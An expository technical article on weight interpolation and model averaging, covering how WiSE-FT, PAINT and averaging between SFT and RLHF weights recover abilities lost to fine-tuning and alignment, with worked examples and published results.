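# Weight interpolation and model averaging to recover capabilities after alignment

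## Lost skills, alignment training and the averaging of weights

Weight interpolation combines two versions of a neural network by averaging their parameters. Researchers use it on language models mainly to recover abilities lost during alignment, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. The averaged network can keep much of what alignment added and regain part of what it removed, and the averaging takes very little computation. How much the network keeps and regains depends on which two versions are averaged and in what proportion.

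### How a model gets its weights

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The architecture determines how the function uses them, and training changes only the numbers. For a given architecture, a model with 7 billion parameters can therefore be described by a list of 7 billion numbers in a fixed order.

Pretraining largely determines a model's weights. The model receives text, largely from the internet, and outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). An optimizer then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but tends to continue a request instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a hand-picked example. When prompted in French for a short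 story about a time-travelling frog, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 produced more writing assignments, while the aligned version wrote the story.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the network on example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. The resulting network is called the SFT model.

Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, then trained a separate network, the reward model, to give higher scores to higher-ranked answers. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the SFT model so that its answers earned more reward. They also subtracted a penalty (the KL penalty) from the reward when the model drifted from the SFT model's probabilities,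 since training hard against an imperfect reward model ends up exploiting its errors. Reward models of this kind predicted the labelers' choices about 72 percent of the time, roughly as often as the labelers agreed with one another.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses a reward model but not PPO. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned the model on the kept answers, and repeated the cycle with the new model.

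Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Its data are pairs of answers to a prompt x, one chosen (y_w) and one rejected (y_l). Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write the loss for one pair as −log σ(βm), with

m = log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls when training raises π/π_ref more for the chosen answer than for the rejected one.

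### The alignment tax

All of these stages rewrite the weights on which the model's earlier skills depend, and tests often show a loss. Researchers call it the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two scores:

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Φ is the score on a suite of general tests, θ_pre is the pretrained model's weights, and θ_safe is its weights after safety alignment. A positive value of Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe) means the model scored lower after alignment.

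In a recent study, Kim and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open, instruction-tuned model, and trained it further with DPO on a public set of human judgments about harmlessness. Its accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 45.25 to 53.92 percent, but its mean score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics fell from 76.86 to 71.44. The mean score of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell only 1.49 points after full training on the same judgments, so the size of the drop depends a good deal on the model.

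To change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put 14 invented conversations before each request. Large models lost little or no ability, although small ones did worse. The loss is harder to avoid when training changes the weights. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength and still could not undo the losses in reading comprehension. Mixing updates on pretraining text into PPO worked much better, but unlike interpolation, it doubled the training time and required the pretraining data, which outsiders seldom have.

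### The formula, and a network small enough to check

Write θ_before for the weights at an earlier stage of training and θ_after for the weights at a later one. The interpolated model is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after

The mixing ratio α ranges from 0, which gives the earlier model, to 1, which gives the later one. The formula applies to each weight separately.

A simple network might have two inputs, two weights and the output y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The max replaces negative sums with zero, a common nonlinearity in real networks. Its weights might be (4, −2) before alignment and (1, −3) after. At α = 0.25, the averaged weights are 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25 and 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−3) = −2.25.

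Now feed in x₁ = x₂ = 1. The earlier network outputs 2. The later one has a sum of −2 and outputs 0. One could also keep both networks, run each of them and average the two outputs in the same proportion, and the results would differ:

| α | Averaged weights | Output from averaged weights | Average of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, −2) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | (3.25, −2.25) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, −2.5) | 0 | 1 |
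| 0.75 | (1.75, −2.75) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (1, −3) | 0 | 0 |

The max causes the entire difference. Without it, the two sums are 2 and −2, and both procedures give 0 at the halfway point. With the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, neither sum is negative, and both procedures give 2.5. A language model has many nonlinear steps across dozens of layers, so a model with averaged weights may not produce sensible text. It does when the loss stays low along the straight line between the two original models, a property called linear mode connectivity.

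Averaging the outputs of several models, or ensembling, is safer than averaging their weights, but it takes more computation with every model added. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, compared the two methods on an image classifier that they had fine-tuned 72 times with different settings. Averaging all the weights gave 79.97 percent accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, while averaging outputs gave 81.19 percent. On five test sets with unusual kinds of images, weight averaging did better, with 51.45 percent against 50.77 percent. The single averaged network therefore came close to the ensemble's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation.

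### Two different lines

Studies of alignment draw the line between different pairs of models, and results for one pair need not hold for the other.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between a base model and its officially released instruction-tuned version. They count any alignment-related training after pretraining as instruction tuning, so their interpolation can span both SFT and preference training. Lin and colleagues interpolated between an SFT model, which they made by instruction-tuning the open model OpenLLaMA-3B, and the same model after preference training, although Hu and colleagues describe that work as starting from the pretrained model. The choice of starting model matters most when α is near 0, because the interpolated model is then close to either a base model that answers requests unreliably or an SFT model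 that already answers them.

The two lines also differ in which lost skills they can recover. Ouyang and colleagues published scores for their 175-billion-parameter models at each stage. F1 measures overlap with a reference answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Few-shot prompts included solved examples, and zero-shot prompts did not.

| Test | Base (GPT-3) | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
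| SQuADv2 reading comprehension, few-shot F1 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
| DROP reading comprehension, few-shot F1 | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
| DROP reading comprehension, zero-shot F1 | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 |
| French to English translation, few-shot BLEU | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |

Most of the loss on SQuADv2 came during PPO, but SFT accounted for nearly 12 of the 14 points lost on zero-shot DROP, so averaging the PPO model with the SFT model would probably recover little there. The PPO model's SQuADv2 tax is 17.80 points against the base model and 13.95 against the SFT model, so a tax figure means little without its baseline. The PPO runs started from a separate fine-tuning run that included 10 percent pretraining data, so the table's SFT column shows a model that is only similar to their starting point.

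### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose four models have scores for reward (0 to 1) and reading comprehension (0 to 100). Model A scores 0.2 and 70, B scores 0.6 and 66, C scores 0.5 and 60, and D scores 0.8 and 52. B beats C on both measures, so someone who cares only about these two has no reason to pick C. B is said to Pareto-dominate C because it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. No model dominates A, B or D, because any model that scores higher than one of them on one measure scores lower on the other. A, B and D form the Pareto front.

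The front depends on which models and measures are compared. Adding a fifth model with 0.7 and 67 would remove B from it. As for the measures, Hu and colleagues found averaged models that dominate the instruction-tuned model on accuracy and calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right). But instruction following improved as the instruction-tuned model's share of the average rose, so adding instruction following as a third measure would probably put that model back on the front.

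Each value of α gives one model, which is one point on such a chart, and a series of values traces a curve. Researchers compare interpolation with another remedy by plotting both curves and checking which lies further out.

### What the method needs and what it costs

Interpolation requires the complete weights of both models. As Hu and colleagues note, that excludes models that companies offer only through an online interface, at least for anyone outside the company. The two models must also have the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

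The models being averaged must also share ancestry, meaning that one descends from the other or both descend from the same pretrained network. For example, the network y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) simply returns x. It has two hidden units, with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 1 in both places but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so every output is zero too. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that networks with separate random starts order their units arbitrarily, so plain averages of them usually fail. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point tends to preserve the order.

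Hu and colleagues point out that averaging requires no further training and can run without GPUs. It produces a single model, which takes the usual amount of compute to run. Most of the work is in testing. Steps of 0.1 between the endpoints produce nine new models, and each must be tested on the lost skills and on the behaviour that alignment added, including safety. That is still far less work than tuning a training setting. When Kim and colleagues varied β in the DPO loss, each of their five values required a new training run, whereas researchers can change α after training.

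### From one training run to many models

Weight averaging is older than language models. Ruppert (1988) and Polyak and Juditsky (1992) studied running averages of the successive solutions in a noisy optimization process. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) turned this into a practical method for deep networks in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. They kept the training steps large, so that the weights moved around a region of good solutions, and took an equal average of points along the way. Ten epochs (passes through the data) of this raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by 0.8 percentage points. Averaging was also used early in RLHF, when Ouyang and colleagues kept a moving average of the weights during their PPO runs.

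Wolfe's *Model Merging* traces the averaging of separate networks to a mid-1990s proposal to average their parameters directly and avoid running an ensemble. The technique became much more useful once many models were trained from the same large pretrained network. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) uses the formula above to interpolate between a pretrained image model and its fine-tuned version. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues averaged many fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network, and in 2023 Lin and colleagues interpolated between a language model's weights before and after RLHF.

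## Interpolating zero-shot and fine-tuned vision models

Two years before Lin and colleagues applied weight interpolation to RLHF, researchers had used it to recover lost abilities in image classifiers. They worked mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model that recognises objects in many styles of image. Fine-tuning CLIP on ordinary photographs makes it better at classifying those but often worse at classifying paintings, sketches and unusual scenes. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Mitchell Wortsman and a team based largely at the University of Washington addressed this by averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, a method they called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning).

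### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on about 400 million captioned images to make the two lists more similar for matching images and captions and less similar for mismatched ones.

To classify an image, one writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the caption whose embedding best matches the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

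The captions' lists can also serve as the columns of a matrix W. The class scores for an image x are then g(x)ᵀW, where g is the image encoder. W acts as the final layer of an ordinary classifier, and fine-tuning can start from it. Each weight in the zero-shot model therefore has a counterpart in the fine-tuned model, which interpolation requires.

### Distribution shift and effective robustness

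The team fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested it on ImageNet and on images that differ systematically from the training images (distribution shift).

Accuracy under shift is hard to interpret alone, because classifiers that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other images too. The team therefore also measured effective robustness, which is the accuracy under shift beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts:

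ρ = Acc_shift − b(Acc_ref)

Acc_ref is accuracy on ImageNet, Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted images, and b is a curve fitted to many models trained only on ImageNet.

A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls both on ImageNet and under shift. Suppose the curve predicts 55 percent accuracy under shift for a model with 80 percent on ImageNet, and 42 percent for one with 70 percent. If a change lowers a model's ImageNet accuracy from 80 to 70 percent and its accuracy under shift from 55 to 50 percent, its effective robustness rises from 0 to 8 points. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) therefore also required an improvement in relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift, in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*.

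Zero-shot CLIP was the first model with substantial effective robustness across the shifts that Wortsman's team studied. Ordinary fine-tuning gave much of it up.

### The two steps and the main result

WiSE-FT fine-tunes the zero-shot model in the usual way, then interpolates between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights using a mixing coefficient α, where α = 0 gives the zero-shot model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one.

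The team tried fine-tuning only the final layer and fine-tuning every layer. If only the final layer changes, the class scores depend linearly on the changed weights, so averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the two models' scores. If every layer changes, the two results differ, as they did in the two-weight network above.

Averaging worked better when every layer was fine-tuned. The table gives accuracy in percent for the team's main model, a large version of CLIP named ViT-L/14@336px, fine-tuned this way.

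| Test set | Images | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A newly collected version of the ImageNet test set | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
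| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older classifier got wrong | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but lowered it on the other four shifted test sets. The averaged model more than recovered the lost accuracy, beating both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on every test set.

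The result does not depend on setting α to exactly 0.5. At α = 0.4, the model matched the fine-tuned model's 86.2 percent on ImageNet and averaged 77.3 percent on the shifted sets. At α = 0.8, it scored 86.9 percent on ImageNet and averaged 73.3 percent on the shifted sets, about the same as the zero-shot model.

When only the final layer was fine-tuned, interpolating with α = 0.5 raised mean accuracy on the shifted datasets from 72.6 to 75.9 percent but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.2 to 83.7 percent.

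### Other datasets and other models

The team repeated the test on six further shifts. Compared with the fine-tuned model, α = 0.5 improved the results by the following amounts:

- 3.5 points on satellite images from new regions and years
- 6.2 points on wildlife photographs from new camera locations (a dataset called iWildCam)
- 1.7 and 2.1 points on two re-collected versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images
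- 9.0 and 23.2 points on two tests with neighbouring frames of a video

Performance on the original distribution fell by at most 0.3 points. The wildlife result is more surprising. On the new cameras, the zero-shot model scored only 15.5 (on a measure that counts rare and common species equally) and the fine-tuned model scored 39.9, yet averaging the two models' weights produced a model that scored 46.1. An earlier model can evidently help even when it performs badly by itself.

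Averaging also helped on the distribution used for fine-tuning. On seven standard datasets, including ImageNet and datasets of car models, food and textures, averaging with α = 0.5 beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

Results varied more across other pretrained models. ALIGN and the two BASIC models resemble CLIP. The JFT model learned from labelled images without captions, so the team built a zero-shot classifier by matching the model's labels to ImageNet's by hand. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then the mean over the same five shifted sets.

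| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| JFT | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

Averaging the weights raised every fine-tuned model's mean accuracy under distribution shift. But it lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 2 points for ALIGN and the JFT model, and BASIC-L remained slightly below its zero-shot accuracy under shift. The JFT model did better with a larger α. At α = 0.8, it was 2.2 points more accurate under shift than the fine-tuned model and within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet.

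### Could gentler fine-tuning do the same?

An alternative is to change the weights less during fine-tuning. The team tested several ways to do this on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy under distribution shift by 8. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor indicator of this loss, since two runs with different learning rates differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 under shift.

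Lower learning rates, fewer passes through the data, early stopping and a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot weights all gave worse trade-offs than the WiSE-FT curve. Only methods that average weights reached it. One of these was an exponential moving average (EMA), a running average that training updates after each step t:

μ_t = dμ_{t−1} + (1 − d)θ_t

Here θ_t is the current weights and d is a number slightly below 1. If the running average starts from the zero-shot weights θ₀, then after T steps it equals

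μ_T = d^T θ₀ + (1 − d^T) m_T

where m_T is a weighted average of the weights visited during fine-tuning, with recent steps counting most. This is weight interpolation with α = 1 − d^T and m_T as the later endpoint. With d = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, for example, α is about 0.63. It is therefore no surprise that this EMA's results fell along the WiSE-FT curve. The practical difference is that changing d requires a new training run, or at least a second running average, while WiSE-FT can try any α afterwards.

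### Different errors and different confidence

Combining two models helps little if they make the same mistakes. The team therefore measured how often only one of the two models, zero-shot or fine-tuned, was right, and found that their predictions were diverse on both ImageNet and the distribution-shifted datasets.

They then checked which model's prediction the averaged model matched in these disagreements. It matched the zero-shot model more often on the shifted sets other than ImageNet-V2, and the fine-tuned model more often on ImageNet. Confidence, measured as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest class scores, followed a similar pattern. It was higher for the zero-shot model under shift and higher for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

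That would explain how a single α can suit both kinds of image. When the scores are averaged, a model that scores one class far above the rest outweighs one whose scores are nearly equal. However, the evidence comes from models with only the final layer fine-tuned, where averaging weights is the same as averaging scores. When every layer is fine-tuned, the explanation also requires the loss to stay low between the two sets of weights.

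### Patching a model for new tasks

The WiSE-FT tests mostly used the same labels on different images. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP could learn one task without losing accuracy on unrelated ones. Its method, PAINT, fine-tunes the image encoder and leaves the text encoder frozen, so the model can still classify images under any labels. PAINT then interpolates between the original and fine-tuned weights, choosing α with held-out images from both the new task and a task the model should retain.

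Patching raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 model by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine tasks chosen because zero-shot CLIP did badly on them, including reading digits, recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite images. Each experiment patched the model on one task and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than 1 point.

One case study by Ilharco and colleagues resembles alignment because it removes an unwanted behaviour. CLIP may label a cat as a dog if someone sticks a note with the word "dog" next to it. They fine-tuned the model on images with wrong labels printed over them, interpolated between the original and fine-tuned weights, and tested the result on 110 real photographs with such notes. Accuracy on these photographs rose by 41 points, while ImageNet accuracy again fell by less than 1 point.

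Patching worked better on larger models, where performance with the best single α came closer to the ideal of choosing a separate α for each task. Fine-tuning also changed the weights less in larger models, perhaps because they need less change to fit new data. Patching worked less well on ResNets, an older architecture, than on vision transformers of similar size.

Repeated patching was harder. Fine-tuning the small ViT-B/32 model on nine tasks in a row without interpolation lowered its combined score, which weights ImageNet and the new tasks equally, by 4.6 points. Interpolating after each task instead raised the score 11 points above its starting value, although the model still forgot some of what it had learned. Training on all nine tasks together and interpolating once worked better. For ViT-L/14, this produced a single model whose combined score was only 0.5 points below that of separate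 specialised models.

Interpolation had a smaller advantage over gentler fine-tuning than in the WiSE-FT tests. It could match the trade-offs produced by early stopping, a penalty on weight changes and other training settings, so its main benefit was needing only one training run. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, was slightly better than interpolation on two of three tasks and worse on the third. However, it needs some of the pretraining data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP.

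Continuing to train on pretraining data alongside the new task, much as Ouyang and colleagues did during RLHF, worked better than interpolation for a model pretrained on 15 million images but not for one pretrained on 400 million. In the second case, the pretraining batches were much smaller than the original ones, which probably made the method less effective.

### Later tests

Other groups have reproduced the basic pattern. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP lowered its mean accuracy on the five shifted sets from 48.7 to 44.2 percent. WiSE-FT raised that mean to 52.4 percent and ImageNet accuracy from 75.9 to 76.6 percent.

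Xiao and colleagues also found a case where averaging hardly helped. Their own method covers parts of the training images with pieces of other images and trains the model to keep its original internal response to the altered images. The resulting model reached 77.5 percent on ImageNet and 53.1 percent under shift without averaging. Interpolating it with zero-shot CLIP improved mean accuracy under shift only when α was close to 1, and even then it lowered ImageNet accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training had moved the weights out of the region where averaging works. There may also have been less to recover, since the model was already much more accurate than zero-shot CLIP under shift.

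Singh and colleagues compared several robustness methods using thousands of training images instead of hundreds of thousands or more. They tested the methods on ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon, a set of tissue images that may contain tumours. Only WiSE-FT with CLIP significantly improved robustness across all three datasets and amounts of data.

The support for averaging is weaker on Camelyon than this suggests. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy there was about 50 percent, which is chance on a two-way choice. Singh and colleagues report the successful setting as α = 1, which under the usual definition is the fine-tuned model with no averaging.

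The choice of pretrained model mattered too. Singh and colleagues also tried MSN, a model pretrained on ImageNet images without labels. MSN had no zero-shot classifier, so they interpolated between a version with only its final layer trained and a fully fine-tuned version. With the full iWildCam training set, the interpolated model scored 5.9 points below their reference model on new cameras, while WiSE-FT with CLIP scored 4.8 points above it.

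Papers from 2026 still use WiSE-FT as a baseline. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), its average accuracy with ViT-B/16 on three shifted test sets is 66.6 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for zero-shot CLIP and 60.4 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. On two sets of especially difficult photographs, it recovers most of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning but scores below zero-shot CLIP, at 50.0 percent compared with 52.5 percent.

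Developers also use interpolation in specialised products. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) interpolates a model for finding clothes in a shop catalogue to keep its performance outside its training catalogue. It chose α on the same benchmarks it reports, which may inflate the scores slightly, although tuning a single number limits overfitting.

In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tested whether a model that had specialised too far could recover. They fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model to name 200 classes of bird, then measured its accuracy, in percent, on those classes and on 348 others absent from the training data.

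| α | Trained classes | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 71.6 |

Fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on the held-out birds by 11.3 points and raised it on the trained ones by 2.3. At α = 0.5, the model recovered nearly all of the lost points and also did slightly better on the trained classes. A second model, trained on descriptions as well as names, rose from 76.0 to 82.0 percent on the held-out birds at the same α. Onda and colleagues treat this as evidence that specialisation can be reversible, but caution that they used only one training seed, one pretrained model and five values of α.

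### How this compares with the alignment tax

Fine-tuned CLIP and an aligned language model both learned broadly in pretraining, then lost some of that breadth in narrower training. In both cases, the earlier weights still exist.

The abilities lost in alignment differ in kind from those lost in these vision models, however. In the main WiSE-FT tests, fine-tuning teaches the same task that the shifted images test. Training on photographs of lemons can help a model recognise a painted lemon, and both endpoints can attempt every image. The averaged model may therefore outperform both. Alignment training teaches a model to be helpful or harmless, while the alignment tax appears in tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. Preference data may add little to those skills, and the earlier model may not help much with harmlessness. PAINT is a closer comparison because its new task differs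 from the one to be preserved. It usually produced a large gain on one task and a small loss on the other.

The earlier endpoint may also differ for language models. Zero-shot CLIP can already do the task in the required form, so Wortsman's team could interpolate with the pretrained model directly. A base language model answers requests unreliably, so an SFT model is a closer counterpart to zero-shot CLIP.

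## Averaging weights from before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues tested weight interpolation as a remedy for the alignment tax in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (first posted in 2023, final version 2024). They aligned a small model, measured the skills it lost, and compared interpolation with most of the standard ways to prevent such losses. Interpolation gave the best trade-off overall, although replaying pretraining data did better on one of the three groups of tests.

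### How the experiment worked

The team used OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion parameters in 26 layers. It takes little compute to train, and its pretraining data are public, so they could also test replay. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting SFT model is both the earlier endpoint of the interpolation and the baseline for the alignment tax, so the tax excludes anything the model lost during SFT.

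Preference training used Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) data. The main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each iteration, the team kept the best of 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, so ten iterations required about 655,000 answers. The team repeated the main tests with DPO and PPO.

They measured the tax on three groups of tests:

- "Common sense" question answering, scored by accuracy: ARC Easy and ARC Challenge (school science), RACE (school reading exams) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning)
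- Reading comprehension, scored by F1: SQuAD and DROP
- French to English translation, scored by BLEU

To interpolate, they averaged the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, using one α for the whole network.

### What training gained and lost

As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation fell steadily. Common sense rose at first and then fell too.

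In the plots, the average reward rose from about 5 to nearly 7. Reading comprehension fell from about 17 F1 to 11, and translation fell from about 30 BLEU to 5. Common sense scores stayed between roughly 54 and 55 percent. The alignment tax was severe for translation but almost negligible for common sense, so small differences between remedies on common sense mean little.

Rewards have no natural unit, but the preference model that Lin and colleagues assume gives them a meaning. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

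P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of 2, about the size of the gain from training, corresponds to a preference of 88 percent, and a gap of 0.4 to 60 percent.

DPO changed the model less. Along its interpolation curve, translation stayed between about 22 and 32 BLEU, but the reward reached only about 6.5. Rejection sampling gave the better trade-off, though Lin and colleagues caution that this comparison is unfair to DPO, which does not directly optimise the reward model's score.

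### Averaging against the alternatives

The team compared interpolation with several remedies that, like it, need no pretraining data. The table lists the main ones.

| Remedy | How it works | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses a model from partway through preference training | Iterations 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| L1 penalty | Penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the weights | Five strengths, 0.04 to 1 |
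| L2 penalty | Penalises the straight-line distance from the SFT weights | Five strengths, 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights | Ranks (matrix sizes) from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalises differences between the model's outputs and the SFT model's | Three strengths, 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ |
| Interpolation | Averages the SFT and aligned weights | α from 0 to 1 |

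All of these remedies reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Interpolation had a better Pareto front than nearly all the others. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the averaged model's use of more diverse features, and they then developed a version with different averaging ratios for different layers.

The plots suggest that averaging could recover nearly all of the lost translation ability and most of the lost reading comprehension while giving up a fifth of the reward gain. Averaged models with rewards between about 6.6 and 7.0 scored about 10 to 30 BLEU on translation and about 14 to 16.5 F1 on reading comprehension. Some of these models used slightly different ratios for different layers. On common sense, averaging appears to have reached about 55.2 percent, slightly better than any model along the training path.

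The experimental design may have favoured averaging. For the penalties, LoRA and distillation, Lin and colleagues ran rejection sampling once, collected the winning answers, and fine-tuned the SFT model on them separately with each remedy. These models may have achieved lower rewards because they learned from other models' answers, whereas the aligned endpoint learned from its own. Early stopping avoids this problem because its models come from the original run.

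LoRA also needed more tuning than the table shows. When the team added LoRA matrices just to the feed-forward parts of the network, only rank 512, the largest, gave reasonable alignment. Rank 16 was enough once they added matrices to the attention parts too.

Moving averages of the weights during training also did worse than interpolation, whereas in the CLIP experiments a moving average fell along the interpolation curve. A possible reason is that the moving average kept too little of the starting model. If the starting weights' share shrinks quickly, the average mostly blends late checkpoints, which may all have lost the skill already.

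### The KL penalty

For PPO, Lin and colleagues also compared interpolation with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties reduced forgetting, but interpolation gave a much better trade-off. Ouyang and colleagues had also found the penalty insufficient.

This may be because the penalty compares the trained model with the SFT model only on answers to the alignment prompts. If those prompts contain little French, the penalty does little to protect translation directly. Interpolation moves every averaged weight back towards its earlier value, including weights that matter only for skills absent from the alignment data.

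The evidence on PPO is more limited than the evidence on rejection sampling because PPO training was unstable. With penalties below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward and began to refuse prompts or stop mid-sentence. Lin and colleagues saw this in more than 20 runs. For their final settings, they trained with three random seeds and kept the best model.

### Where replay won

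Lin and colleagues tried five amounts of replay (pretraining text mixed into preference training), ranging from a quarter to four times the amount of alignment data.

Replay beat interpolation on reading comprehension but lost on common sense and translation. (The introduction to an early version of the paper lists reading comprehension among interpolation's wins, but the results in both versions give it to replay.)

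Replay's likely weakness is that it covers too little of the pretraining data. OpenLLaMA learned from 1.2 trillion tokens, and a small sample may contain very little that exercises a particular skill, such as French translation. Lin and colleagues put the replayed share at about 0.03 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, but they also describe replaying four times the 400 million tokens of alignment data, which would be 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13 percent. The argument holds for any of these figures, and it fits the CLIP patching results, where continued pretraining beat interpolation only for the model with the smaller pretraining set.

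Replay's better result still matters to a developer who has the pretraining data and cares about one skill. They could choose replayed text that suits that skill instead of sampling it at random, though this experiment did not test targeted selection.

### What α = 0.2 means

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 as a default. They state that it consistently reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment, and they expect it to work for other tasks. But it is unclear whether the 0.2 weight applies to the model from before or after RLHF.

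The formula is (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where θ₀ is the SFT model's weights and θ is the weights after RLHF. The implementation notes also describe the SFT model as the start of the interpolation line and the RLHF model as its end. Taken literally, α = 0.2 means 80 percent SFT model and 20 percent aligned model. It would be surprising if such a model kept all of the alignment gain.

The plots in Lin and colleagues suggest that α is the SFT model's share of the average. For rejection sampling, the reward ranges from about 5 to 7 over the whole interpolation curve, but only from about 6 to 7 in a plot limited to α between 0.1 and 0.6. If α were the aligned model's share, a model that was nine-tenths SFT model (α = 0.1) would have about half of the reward gain. Another plot uses only base values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and its rewards are all between about 6.6 and 7.0, close to the fully aligned model's.

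A test on Zephyr-7B, a larger model trained with DPO, is also consistent with this interpretation. A layer-by-layer average with α = 0.2 scored 38.93 on reading comprehension, closer to the aligned model's 37.47 than to the scores of around 42 at the other end of the curve.

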